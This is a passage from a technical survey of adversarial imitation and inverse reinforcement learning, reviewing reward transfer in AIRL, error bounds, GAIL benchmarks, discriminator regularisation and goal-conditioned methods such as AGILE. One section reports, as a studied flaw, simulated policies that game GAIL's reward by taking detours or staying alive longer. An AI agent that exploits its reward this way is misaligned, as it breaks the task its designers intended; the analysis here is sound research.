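Fu and colleagues first tested this in small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. When they redrew the transition probabilities and trained a new policy on the learned reward, the policy was optimal. When the learned reward also depended on the action, the new policy did only slightly better than random.

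They then tested the reward on two control tasks. In one, a point moves through a small maze to a goal, and the gap in the wall switches sides after the reward is learned. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learns to run, and a new policy then has to control an ant with two shrunken, disabled legs. Only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently in the changed maze. On the disabled ant, a policy trained on its reward scored 130.3, and the ant learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs. GAIL's policy, moved over unchanged, scored −58.8. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so AIRL's reward was good enough to get the ant moving but achieved only 41% of that score.

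*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeated both tests, with five runs each, and added a method of its own:

| Reward used to train the new policy | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −4.98 | 432.7 |
| AIRL, state only | −8.07 | 175.5 |
| AIRL, state and action | −19.28 | 46.1 |
| The paper's own method, state and action | −7.01 | 348.4 |

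State-only AIRL again reached 41% of the true reward's score on the ant. According to the paper, this is because the true reward penalises large forces at the joints, a penalty that a function of the state cannot express, so the ant moves too aggressively and sometimes flips over. The theorem's first assumption is therefore false in one of the two tasks meant to demonstrate the theorem. The new method lets the reward depend on actions and replaces h with an estimate of how much the agent's actions can influence what happens next. It reached 81% on the ant, so a reward that depends on actions can also transfer.

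Hiding the action also lowers performance when the environment stays the same. On HalfCheetah, Fu and colleagues' AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. In their control tasks, g was a linear function of the state, which has little room to encode details of the training environment. The good transfer may therefore come partly from that restriction, and not only from the split between g and h.

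### Disputes over the transfer result

Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced AIRL's reinforcement learning algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and so needs fewer interactions with the environment. The method imitated well. Its reward worked in the changed maze, though with high variance, but failed on the disabled ant. Arnob suggests that the leg sizes in the original test may have made the task easier for AIRL, but did not test this.

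*f-IRL* (2020) also paired AIRL with SAC, but AIRL failed to imitate the expert even in the original environments. After extensive tuning, it reached 19% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah and at most 1% on three other tasks. The paper's method learns a state-only reward without a separate shaping function, by following the gradient of a divergence between the states that the expert and the policy visit. Policies trained from scratch on that reward in the original environments reached between 82% and 102% of the expert's return, which is direct evidence that a reward can remain useful after training. The evidence on transfer is weaker. The method scored 141.1 on the disabled ant, against 130.3 for AIRL, but the AIRL score is identical to the one Fu and colleagues published, so this is probably not a fresh comparison.

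In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute poor transfer to learning the reward with SAC. They instead learned the reward with PPO, a standard algorithm that uses only fresh experience, and then trained the new policy with SAC. Across three maze transfers and two ant transfers, with five runs each, this worked nearly as well as training SAC on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC did poorly. This fits the failures in the two earlier papers, but the reason is less clear. They give a proof that SAC's entropy bonus leaks information about the old dynamics into the reward, but it assumes an expert without that bonus, whereas the theory behind AIRL assumes both expert and learner have it. A follow-up paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), reports the same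 pattern and attributes it to the extra variance from reusing old experience.

Both papers also propose replacing the decomposability condition with a condition on the rank of a matrix. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy, and I the identity matrix. They say that, as γ approaches one, AIRL recovers the reward up to a constant if the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states. The follow-up paper models an unknown environment as a random matrix and shows that large ones almost always satisfy this condition. It concludes that AIRL is not the cause of poor transfer.

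The rank condition isn't enough. The three rooms satisfy it, since P − I has rank 2, but the rewards (0, 1, −1) and (2, −1, −3) for S, A and B produce the same behaviour there and different behaviour elsewhere. The proof shows that a potential which changes no rewards must be constant, but it doesn't rule out potentials that do change them. The random matrices are also unlike most physical tasks, because they let the agent jump from almost any state to any other, while a maze only allows moves to neighbouring positions.

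Another approach is to learn from several experts who want the same thing in different environments. If one expert works in the original building and another in the one with swapped buttons, a reward for pressing button a can't explain both experts' behaviour. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that earlier guarantees for two experts require knowing their policies exactly, and can fail when the learner has only demonstrations. It gives an algorithm with guarantees for that more realistic case.

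### Reuse in randomly generated games

The maze and the ant each involve a single change, but the games in *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2020) generate a new level for every episode. This makes it easy for the discriminator to identify demonstrations from features of the expert's levels, such as the numbers of objects and enemies, instead of from the player's behaviour.

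They therefore learned the reward on a small fixed set of levels, with one demonstration for each, and trained the policy on the same levels. The discriminator could then no longer use the level to tell the policy's play from the demonstrations. Afterwards they froze the reward and used it to train a new policy on the full range of random levels. Near-expert play took 40 demonstrations in a game about finding the way through several rooms, 20 in two tasks from a second game and 10 in a third. Plain AIRL, trained on random levels from the start, failed with 100 demonstrations but succeeded on three of the four tasks with 1,000. A fixed set of 30 levels was too small for the first game, because the policy did well on those levels but the reward didn't generalise to others.

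They compared this with GAIL policies trained on the same fixed levels:

| Task | New policy trained on AIRL's reward | GAIL policy, moved over |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 12.19 | 9.00 |
| Collecting potions | 3.78 | 1.71 |
| Maze | 141.87 | 33.77 |
| Ranged attack | 2.30 | 1.01 |

The comparison gives AIRL an advantage, because its policy was trained on random levels and GAIL's was not. But a reusable reward is what makes this extra training possible without new demonstrations. Sestini and colleagues also took the reward from an earlier point in training because the final one might have overfitted, so the last discriminator may not be the best one to freeze.

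### How errors grow with the length of the task

Adversarial training is also supposed to need fewer demonstrations than copying, especially on long tasks. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, put this in terms of the effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. If ε is the remaining training error, the reward that a copying policy loses relative to the expert is at most

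2√2 · R · H² · √ε

where R is the largest reward for one step. They give an example in which a loss proportional to H² really occurs. For GAIL, the bound is proportional to H√ε, so the contrast between quadratic and linear growth is the same as in the moment-matching game.

This comparison is not entirely one-sided, because ε means different things for the two methods. For copying, it covers only the states the expert visits. For GAIL, it is the divergence between occupancy measures, which already includes the effect of drifting into unfamiliar states and is harder to make small. Xu and colleagues say that their result does not make GAIL better overall.

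With m recorded steps from an expert who never randomises, their bound for copying shrinks as H²/m, while the sampling error in their analysis of GAIL shrinks only as 1/√m. If GAIL's loss is H times that error, then ignoring constants and network sizes, GAIL has the better bound until m reaches H², or 10,000 steps for H = 100, and copying has the better bound after that. These worst-case bounds don't predict which method will do better on a particular task, but they suggest adversarial training helps most when demonstrations are scarce and tasks are long.

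Dylan Foster and colleagues go further in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), and argue that the quadratic growth mostly comes from how people analysed copying. They count complete demonstrations, n, and ask how likely the learner is to depart from the expert at any point in an episode. If the expert never randomises and the learner can represent the expert's policy, that probability is at most about log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner could have chosen from. A departure can cost no more than the total reward available in an episode. The expected loss is therefore at most about

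(total reward available) × log|Π| / n

Task length doesn't appear separately in the bound. If each of the T steps gives a reward of up to 1, the loss grows in proportion to T, as in the adversarial bounds, but if the only reward is 1 for success at the end, the loss doesn't grow with T.

This is consistent with the older result that a per-step error of ε can lead to a loss of εT². A longer demonstration contains more examples, and a model that uses the same parameters at every step learns from all of them, so ε falls roughly as 1/T. The quadratic growth returns if the learner needs a separate policy for each step, because log|Π| then grows with T as well. For experts who do randomise, the loss generally falls more slowly, as 1/√n.

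Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, even methods that interact with the environment and question the expert cannot improve on this guarantee. An argument for adversarial training therefore needs a more specific reason than long tasks, such as a learner that can't represent the expert's policy or a task with a structure that copying doesn't exploit.

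### When checking is easier than producing

Gokul Swamy and colleagues describe one such structure in a 2025 paper, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They start by asking why, for language models, fitting a reward to data and then training a policy on that reward often works better than fitting the policy to the same data directly. This is puzzling because the reward model cannot contain more information about what people want than the data did, and the policy's own samples add none.

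If rewards and policies are equally complicated, learning a reward first gains nothing over learning the policy directly. Suppose the reward model can represent log π for every policy π. The policy that maximises this reward plus entropy is π itself, so choosing the most likely reward and then optimising it gives the same answer as choosing the most likely policy.

Learning a reward first helps when a good output is easier to recognise than to produce. Take a maze with 100 squares and four possible moves in each, where the expert always heads for one square and stays there. There are 4¹⁰⁰ ways to assign a move to every square, so log|Π| is about 139. But if we assume that the reward is for being on a single goal square, there are only 100 possible rewards, and the log of that is 4.6. One demonstration that ends on the goal is enough to identify the reward. The learner then needs practice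 in the maze, but no more demonstrations, to find a route from every other square. Reinforcement learning narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, using judgements of which of two summaries was better. Training on fresh samples scored by a learned reward worked better than training directly on the judgements. The advantage disappeared when the summaries were only two words long, which made writing one about as easy as judging one. It also disappeared when the score was the word overlap with a hidden reference summary, because judging then requires knowing roughly what to write. The experiments used preferences, not demonstrations, but the argument about the size of the search applies to both.

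Whether a discriminator benefits from a simple reward depends on what it has to learn. An ordinary discriminator estimates a density ratio, which can be as complicated as the policy. The structured version only has to learn the reward, so it is more likely to benefit when the reward is simple.

### Convergence with neural networks

Ho and Ermon's saddle-point proof assumes the trainer can adjust the occupancy measure directly. With a neural network, the trainer adjusts weights instead, and the objective loses the convex-concave shape that the proof relies on. In 2020 Yufeng Zhang, Qi Cai and colleagues proved that GAIL with alternating updates converges to the best solution for very wide two-layer networks, which behave almost like linear functions during training. No comparable proof covers the deep networks that people use in practice.

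Because an ideal discriminator can memorise a finite dataset, Xu and colleagues analyse one restricted to a given class of networks. It measures the largest difference in average output that any network in the class can find between the expert's data and the policy's. This gap generalises from a sample if the class is simple enough. However, their analysis also needs the class to be rich to guarantee that a policy with a small gap earns nearly as much true reward as the expert.

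## Experiments in simulated control

The convergence proofs assume ideal discriminators or very wide networks, so experiments are needed to test whether adversarial training works with ordinary ones. Ho and Ermon first tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks. Three were small classic problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and the other six used the physics simulator MuJoCo. The hardest was Humanoid, in which the policy receives 376 measurements and outputs 17 control signals to make a human-shaped body walk.

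Each task has a hand-written reward. Ho and Ermon trained an expert policy on it, recorded the expert, and then trained new policies from the recordings alone. They brought the reward back at the end to score the results:

| Task | Demonstrations | Copying | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
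| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

GAIL did far better than copying when demonstrations were scarce, and the gap usually narrowed with more of them. The exception was Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. With four demonstrations, GAIL did worse than a random policy, which scores −43. A small entropy bonus improved GAIL's score to −32, still well behind copying. Ho and Ermon also tried the older methods that match a fixed list of features. These did about as well as GAIL on the classic problems but worse than random on Ant.

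Each score on the five largest tasks comes from a single trained policy, so only large differences between scores are informative. On Walker, a two-legged body, copying the demonstrations scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations and 1,264 with 18, which suggests how unreliable a single run can be.

Ho and Ermon also kept only about one step in 20 from the recordings, so there was less data than the number of demonstrations suggests. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, note that this was meant to make the task harder, and that copying is competitive with GAIL when trained on the full recordings. The results therefore support adversarial training when data is very scarce, which is also when the error bounds favour it.

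### Few demonstrations, many simulated steps

To learn from four demonstrations of about 50 steps each, or about 200 steps in total, GAIL took 25 million steps in the simulator on most of the MuJoCo tasks and 75 million on Humanoid. The expert needed about as many steps to learn from the true reward, so GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed but not the amount of practice. A real robot that receives 20 commands a second would need about two weeks of continuous movement to collect 25 million steps.

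GAIL needs many simulated steps largely because it discards its samples after each update. Kostrikov and colleagues keep them in a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which training draws random batches. The discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the buffer's contents. Whenever the policy trains on an old step, the latest discriminator scores that step again, which keeps its reward up to date. This reduced the number of simulated steps needed by a factor of about 10 on average.

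As with the stored samples in AMP, the buffer makes the discriminator's output only approximately right for the current policy. Suppose 80% of the policy's poems now rhyme, like the poet's, but only 50% of the poems in the buffer do. An ideal discriminator then gives 0.62 to a rhymed poem and 0.29 to an unrhymed one, so the reward still favours rhyme even though the policy already rhymes as often as the poet. In principle, the trainer can correct this by giving more weight to samples that the current policy is likely to produce. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out because they are hard to estimate and can make training noisy, and found that the method worked well without them.

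### Rewards for staying alive or giving up

Kostrikov and colleagues also found that some of GAIL's success may have little to do with the demonstrations. They replaced the discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5. On Hopper, a one-legged body that has to hop forwards, a policy trained on this constant reward scored around 1,000, which is about a third of the expert's score and higher than the score from copying real demonstrations.

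An episode of Hopper ends when the body falls over. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so the policy earns more by staying up longer, regardless of how the discriminator scores its behaviour, and staying up happens to be necessary for hopping forwards.

The same reward is harmful when the task is to finish quickly. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from a start to a midpoint and then to a goal, where the episode ends. Another policy goes back to the start once before finishing. With γ = 0.99 and an ideal discriminator trained against this slower policy, a step to the midpoint earns 0.69, a step back earns 0 and the step to the goal earns 1.10. The detour therefore has a higher discounted return (2.44) than the direct route (1.78).

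Even an ideal, fully updated discriminator doesn't prevent this reward hacking, because the fault lies in how the trainer adds up the rewards. Once the policy matches the expert exactly, both forward steps earn 0.69, but the direct route is worth 1.38 and the detour 2.04, so the next policy update brings the detour back.

The proof for GAIL assumes that behaviour continues forever, but the usual code stops counting reward when an episode ends, which amounts to a reward of zero from then on. Kostrikov and colleagues add an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end of an episode and never leaves. They also add this state to the demonstrations, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as it does for any other state. When the policy matches the demonstrations perfectly, the absorbing state also gives a reward of 0.69 per step. The direct route is now worth 69.3 and the detour 68.6,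 so the agent gains nothing by taking the detour.

Negative rewards can encourage a policy to end the episode early. The reward log D is negative at every step, so a policy can get the highest return by falling over at once. The log-odds reward can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the policy's clumsy behaviour from the expert's, so nearly all the rewards are negative and the policy may still learn to end the episode.

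Kostrikov and colleagues tested the absorbing-state remedy on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another as quickly as possible. People recorded 600 demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller. GAIL's reward without the absorbing state failed completely, while the full method soon learned to imitate the demonstrations.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, found the same bias on five tasks in which better behaviour makes episodes longer, including Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid. Without absorbing states, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards. Adding absorbing states removed this advantage. GAIL's original scores on those four tasks therefore probably came partly from the survival bonus. HalfCheetah isn't one of the five, so its result with four demonstrations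 is cleaner evidence that the policy learned something from the discriminator.

### Discriminators that are too accurate

A discriminator can also fail by separating the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour too sharply. Suppose the demonstrations show jumps of one metre and the policy can only manage 20 centimetres. The discriminator might output 0 for anything below 90 centimetres and 1 for anything above. It classifies every jump correctly, but a 30-centimetre jump earns no more reward than a 20-centimetre one, so the policy gets no signal that it is improving.

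A gradient penalty makes such sharp boundaries costly. It adds a term to the discriminator's loss of the form

λ(‖∇D‖ − k)²

where ‖∇D‖ is how steeply the output changes with the input, k is a target steepness, usually 0 or 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The discriminator's output then has to rise more gradually between 20 centimetres and a metre, and slightly higher jumps earn slightly more.

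Another approach is to add noise to the discriminator's inputs, so that demonstrations and policy samples overlap. The right amount is hard to choose, because too little noise has no effect when the two are far apart. Three years before AMP, Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, proposed a way to adjust the noise automatically. An encoder network turns each input x into a small cloud of possible codes, E(z | x), and the discriminator sees only a random code z from that cloud. Training then minimises

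discriminator loss + β × (average KL(E(z | x) ‖ N(0, I)) − I)

where N(0, I) is a standard Gaussian distribution and the last I is a limit on how much information the codes may carry about the inputs. The weight β goes up when the codes exceed the limit and down when they are within it.

An example with one-dimensional codes shows why this works. The encoder could centre the demonstrations at +1 and the policy's samples at −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Each distribution then has a KL divergence of 0.5, the limit that Peng and colleagues used. The distributions overlap, so even the best discriminator is right only 84% of the time, and an attempt encoded halfway between them gets an intermediate score. If the trainer only added noise to the codes, the network could move the distributions further apart until the noise didn't matter, but here that would push the KL divergence over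 the limit.

They tested the method by training a simulated humanoid on one motion-capture clip per skill. The table gives the average error in the joint angles, in radians:

| Reward | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL, noise on the inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| GAIL, gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
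| GAIL, bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| GAIL, bottleneck and gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-made reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck helped most on the acrobatic skills and the dance. Running was easy enough that a gradient penalty did just as well. With both remedies, the policy beat one trained on the hand-made reward on the dance and the run. Peng and colleagues used only three random seeds per method, but several of the gaps are large. Adjusting β automatically also mattered. When they fixed β at a small value, the results fell to the level of GAIL's, and a large value sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy.

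The bottleneck also let the humanoid learn to run from a video of a simulated runner, which GAIL could not do, and it made AIRL's rewards easier to reuse. Peng and colleagues learned a reward in a maze with two internal walls, then trained a new policy on it in a mirror image of the maze. The new policy scored −0.2 with plain AIRL, 74 with the bottleneck, and 156.5 with both the bottleneck and a gradient penalty. The expert scored 153.2. In the simpler maze from Fu and colleagues' tests, a gradient penalty alone was enough.

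### Discriminators that learn the wrong cues

A discriminator with limited information keeps whatever best separates the demonstrations from the policy's samples, which may have nothing to do with the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images. People controlled the arms by hand to record 100 demonstrations per task. A policy scored one point for each step during which the task was complete, up to a maximum of 200.

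The clearest case of a discriminator relying on irrelevant details comes from a task in which an arm lifts a red block. GAIL, modified to end episodes once they seemed to be succeeding, scored about 165. When Żołna and colleagues put two more blocks on the table, which the arm could ignore, the score dropped to about 30. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations, and it classified any other arrangement as the policy's, however well the arm was lifting.

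Two further tests support this explanation. Starting the policy's training episodes from the arrangements in the demonstrations, which made the positions useless as a cue, improved performance a lot. In the second test, the discriminator gave outputs near 1 for the demonstrations in its training set but classified 25 newly recorded ones as coming from the policy.

This failure is the reverse of reward hacking, since the policy does the task well but gets little reward. Updating the discriminator makes the problem worse. Early in training, the discriminator can identify the policy by the arm's clumsy movements. As the arm improves, that difference disappears, and the discriminator has to use others to stay accurate, such as the blocks' starting positions or the brightness of the room. The arm can't change these, whereas an image generator controls every pixel and can remove any such difference.

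General limits on the discriminator don't solve this problem, because the discriminator has to detect where the red block is to reward lifting it. Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the network can magnify differences between inputs. This helped slightly, but the method still failed when there were extra blocks.

Their own remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode, from both the demonstrations and the policy. The task has not begun by then, so any difference between the two sets of frames must be irrelevant to it. TRAIL reverses the discriminator's training objective on these frames whenever it classifies at least half of them correctly, so that it unlearns the cues it was using. Frames from a policy that moves at random, recorded in both settings, worked about as well.

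With this change, the score with extra blocks rose from about 30 to about 180. TRAIL also matched the human demonstrators on four harder or similar tasks, including stacking and insertion, while plain GAIL failed on all four. TRAIL also worked when the robot's gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations. It depended on randomly altering the images during training, such as by changing the brightness or crop, and without this it scored only about 10 with the extra blocks. It also can't detect an irrelevant difference that only appears later in an episode, unless the designer finds other examples that isolate it.

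Another test by Żołna and colleagues should make people cautious about scores on easy tasks. Every demonstration frame received a reward of 1 and every frame from the policy received 0, so the reward contained no information about which of the policy's attempts were better. On the plain lifting task, this still reached about half of TRAIL's score, because the demonstrations were in the replay buffer and the policy could learn from their rewards, but it learned nothing when the extra blocks were present.

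A robot arm can also get stuck because it has copied most of a task and has little incentive to try the rest. In *Learning from Guided Play* (2021), Trevor Ablett, Bryan Chan and Jonathan Kelly addressed this by adding demonstrations of simpler auxiliary tasks, such as reaching and lifting, and training a separate discriminator for each. A scheduler switches the arm between the main task and the auxiliary ones, which forces it to practise movements it would otherwise neglect. On simulated manipulation tasks, this worked better than copying or standard adversarial training. The method requires demonstrations of the auxiliary tasks, but a trainer can reuse them for other main tasks.

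### Half a million training runs

Most of these papers tested a new component while holding nearly everything else fixed, so it is hard to know which components matter in combination. Orsini and colleagues at Google varied more than 50 choices together and trained over 500,000 policies. They picked each setting's value at random, removed clearly bad options, and then trained more than 250,000 policies with the remaining options for the main experiment.

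The experiments used ten tasks. Five involved MuJoCo bodies, and the others used a simulated hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and hammer tasks each counted twice, once with demonstrations from a trained policy and once with human demonstrations. The reported result for each option was the 95th percentile of scores among configurations that included it, which is roughly what a researcher could expect after trying 13 random configurations and keeping the best.

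Several specialised techniques mattered less than earlier papers had suggested. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, which many papers use as their main tests, well-tuned policies performed excellently without any explicit limit on the discriminator. Limits helped on harder tasks, and spectral normalisation was the best overall. But gradient penalties were no better than dropout and weight decay, which are standard ways to reduce overfitting in ordinary classifiers.

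Without explicit limits on the discriminator, its best learning rate was more than 100 times lower than the policy's. A discriminator that learns very slowly is less likely to become too accurate, so Orsini and colleagues suspect that the low rate has the same effect as an explicit limit. A discriminator with a single hidden layer was enough on every task.

Algorithms that reuse old experience from a replay buffer needed far fewer simulated steps than PPO, and keeping all of that experience usually worked best. Ho and Ermon had suggested starting from a policy trained by behavioural cloning to reduce the number of steps, but this hardly helped. The cloned policy got worse as soon as adversarial training began because the discriminator scoring it still had random weights.

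In this larger study, the forward-KL reward did much worse than any of the other rewards, although Ghasemipour and colleagues had found that it worked almost as well as the reverse-KL reward. The forward-KL formula contains an exponential, so its rewards can become very large, and limiting their size helped. Scaling the inputs often had a larger effect than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm, though many papers barely mention it. Scaling could help or hurt a lot, and the best method varied by task.

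The best methods depended on the source of the demonstrations. The log-odds reward did best with demonstrations from trained policies, while −log(1 − D) did best with human ones. Smaller discriminators with stronger limits also did best with human demonstrations. Hiding the demonstrator's actions from the discriminator helped with human demonstrations but usually hurt with those from trained policies.

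People pause to think and may act differently in the same situation. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this makes it impossible to match human behaviour exactly, and that the reward −log(1 − D) is therefore safer because its divergence, unlike reverse KL, is always finite.

However, the difference may also have arisen because the people could stop when they thought they had finished, while the policy always had to continue for exactly 200 steps. This alone would prevent an exact match, and it isn't a general feature of human behaviour. With only two tasks, it is hard to separate the two explanations. Still, researchers who test only on artificial demonstrations may choose settings that are wrong for human ones.

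Careful tuning can also improve the alternatives to adversarial training. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, automatically tuned GAIL and a range of related methods in a single setup. They mainly recommended considering methods without an adversary, partly because adversarial training is unstable. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, disagree, saying that recent non-adversarial methods have had mixed results, often no better than adversarial ones, and are harder to use when the demonstrations don't include actions.

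### Discovered and flow-based rewards

Chirra and colleagues looked for a better way to convert the discriminator's output into a reward. They started with four existing formulas and asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to combine pairs of them into new ones. They trained policies with each new formula, kept the best formulas and repeated the process. The search took three hours and tried 200 formulas on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders. The winner was

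r(x) = ½ × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1)

where x is the discriminator's log-odds and sigmoid(x) is just D. Its main difference from GAIL's reward is how little it pays for poor behaviour:

| Log-odds | −log(1 − D) | D | Discovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

A policy that acts almost at random typically has log-odds of −2. GAIL gives such behaviour 18% of the reward it gives a perfect match, while the discovered reward function gives it less than 1%. The discovered reward also can't exceed 1, which helps keep training stable. D alone, which Damani and colleagues chose as the reward for language models, has the same upper limit but did worse than the discovered reward on Space Invaders.

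On the game used for the search, the new reward raised the normalised score by 12.5% over GAIL's. It also outperformed all four existing formulas on two other games. On five simulated bodies it had the highest average score, although its median was slightly below that of the log-odds reward. These tests used 16 random seeds, more than most papers in this area use.

The discovered reward's advantage over GAIL depends on how the trainer limits the discriminator. Across three games, it scored 0.85 to GAIL's 0.73 with a gradient penalty, and 0.80 to GAIL's 0.32 with spectral normalisation. But GAIL scored higher with no limit, by 0.85 to 0.80, and with an entropy bonus for the discriminator, by 0.73 to 0.61. The discovered reward does not correspond to any standard divergence, so there is no proof that it leads the policy to match the demonstrations.

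Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FM-IRL*, changed the discriminator itself. They used flow matching, a method for generating data that learns how to move random noise, in small steps, until it resembles the training examples. The model's error on a given state and action is small if the training data contains similar ones. They trained one such model on both the demonstrations and the policy's behaviour, with a label for which is which, so it gives two errors for each step. The log-odds reward is then simple:

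reward = error under the "policy" label − error under the "demonstration" label

The policy is a small ordinary network, which takes less compute to train and run than a flow model. Wan and colleagues also penalise the policy when its actions differ from those the flow model generates, because a powerful discriminator can overfit and give misleading rewards in unfamiliar states.

The experiments covered six tasks with four seeds each. The new method had the best final result on all of them except one in which an ant walks to a goal, where behavioural cloning did about as well. Another test increased the randomness of the starting and goal positions in a task where a simulated hand rotates a cube. The new method still succeeded more than 95% of the time with 1.5 times the original randomness, while GAIL's success rate fell from about 91% to nearly 50% with only a slight increase.

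Another test used demonstrations of different quality on Walker, and compared the method with copying by a flow-matching model:

| Demonstrator's score | Copying | Wan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 265 | 218 | 99 |
| 1,966 | 1,342 | 2,093 |
| 2,662 | 1,579 | 2,618 |
| 4,654 | 1,747 | 4,061 |
| 5,357 | 2,014 | 4,287 |

The method came much closer than copying did to matching a competent demonstrator, but learned almost nothing from a very bad one. Wan and colleagues say it surpassed the demonstrator in two cases, but the table shows only one, by 127 points, with a standard deviation across seeds of 312. One would expect these results from a method that aims to match its demonstrations. The comparison doesn't include GAIL, so the advantage over copying may come mostly from practice in the simulator and not from flow matching.

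### Tuning with the true reward

All these benchmarks have a true reward, which researchers hide from the policy but use themselves. Orsini and colleagues ranked every configuration by its true score, which makes it easy to keep the best of 13, but someone training a policy to write poems has no such score. Tuning matters a lot here because input scaling and the discriminator's learning rate changed the results so much. Orsini and colleagues found one set of values that did well on all ten tasks, which is somewhat reassuring, but they still used the true score to choose the input scaling and the discriminator's learning rate separately for each task.

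Researchers can choose settings without the true reward. Chirra and colleagues ranked their formulas by the distance between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrations. Distance is a sensible measure for game states or joint angles, but it would be much less useful for poems. Żołna and colleagues used the discriminator's scores to decide when to cut an episode short. This worked well on three tasks, though not as well as using the true reward.

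The benchmark demonstrations are also unusually easy to explain with a reward. In most benchmarks, the expert is a policy trained on the same reward that is later used for scoring, so some reward is certain to account for its behaviour. A person's aims may not match the official reward. In Orsini and colleagues' door task, the reward is highest when the door is fully open, but people sometimes stopped a little earlier, so a policy that imitated them perfectly would lose points.

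## Experiments with goals given as examples or instructions

Sometimes the only available examples show the finished task, such as a photograph of a laid table. A discriminator can still learn from these by comparing them with the states the policy reaches.

### Learning what an instruction means

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained a single policy to follow many instructions. Their method, AGILE, starts from a dataset of instructions, each paired with a state that satisfies it. The discriminator takes an instruction and a state, and estimates the probability that the state satisfies the instruction. Its positive examples come from the dataset, and its negative examples are states that the policy has reached, paired with the instruction it was following at the time. The policy gets a reward of 1 at every step where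 the discriminator's output is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The discriminator doesn't receive the policy's actions, so the reward for an instruction depends only on the states the policy reaches.

The AGILE experiments use GridLU, a five-by-five grid containing blocks in three shapes and three colours. The policy moves around the grid, picks blocks up and drops them elsewhere. A typical instruction is to place a red circle directly above a blue square. Many states satisfy it, because the pair can be anywhere on the grid and the positions of the other blocks don't matter.

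### When successes count as failures

AGILE trains its discriminator on the policy's states as negatives, and these labels become less accurate as the policy improves. At first, nearly all of the states fail to satisfy the instruction, so the labels are right. Later, many states satisfy it but are still labelled negative. The discriminator becomes less accurate, and the policy gets worse.

Suppose the instruction is to build a line of blocks. Half the example states have the line on the left of the grid and half on the right. Building on the left is easier for the policy, so 80% of its stored states show a line on the left and 20% show no line. Out of 100 examples and 100 policy states, 50 examples and 80 policy states show a line on the left. An ideal discriminator therefore gives a state with a line on the left a probability of 50/130, or 0.38, of being an example. That is below 0.5, so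 the policy gets no reward for following the instruction.

Bahdanau and colleagues correct this by ranking the negatives by the discriminator's output and discarding the highest-scoring ones, which are probably successes. Their best setting discarded 75%. In the example, that removes 75 of the 80 lines, leaving 5 lines and 20 failures, so lines now make up 20 of every 100 negatives. Because AGILE keeps positives and negatives equal in number, the output for a line on the left rises to 50/70, or 0.71, and the policy gets its reward again.

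In this example, the correction stops working once more than 87.5% of the stored states are successes, because too many of them remain after the cut. AGILE stores states from each whole episode, including those before the policy reaches the goal, so some stored states are still failures even when nearly every episode succeeds.

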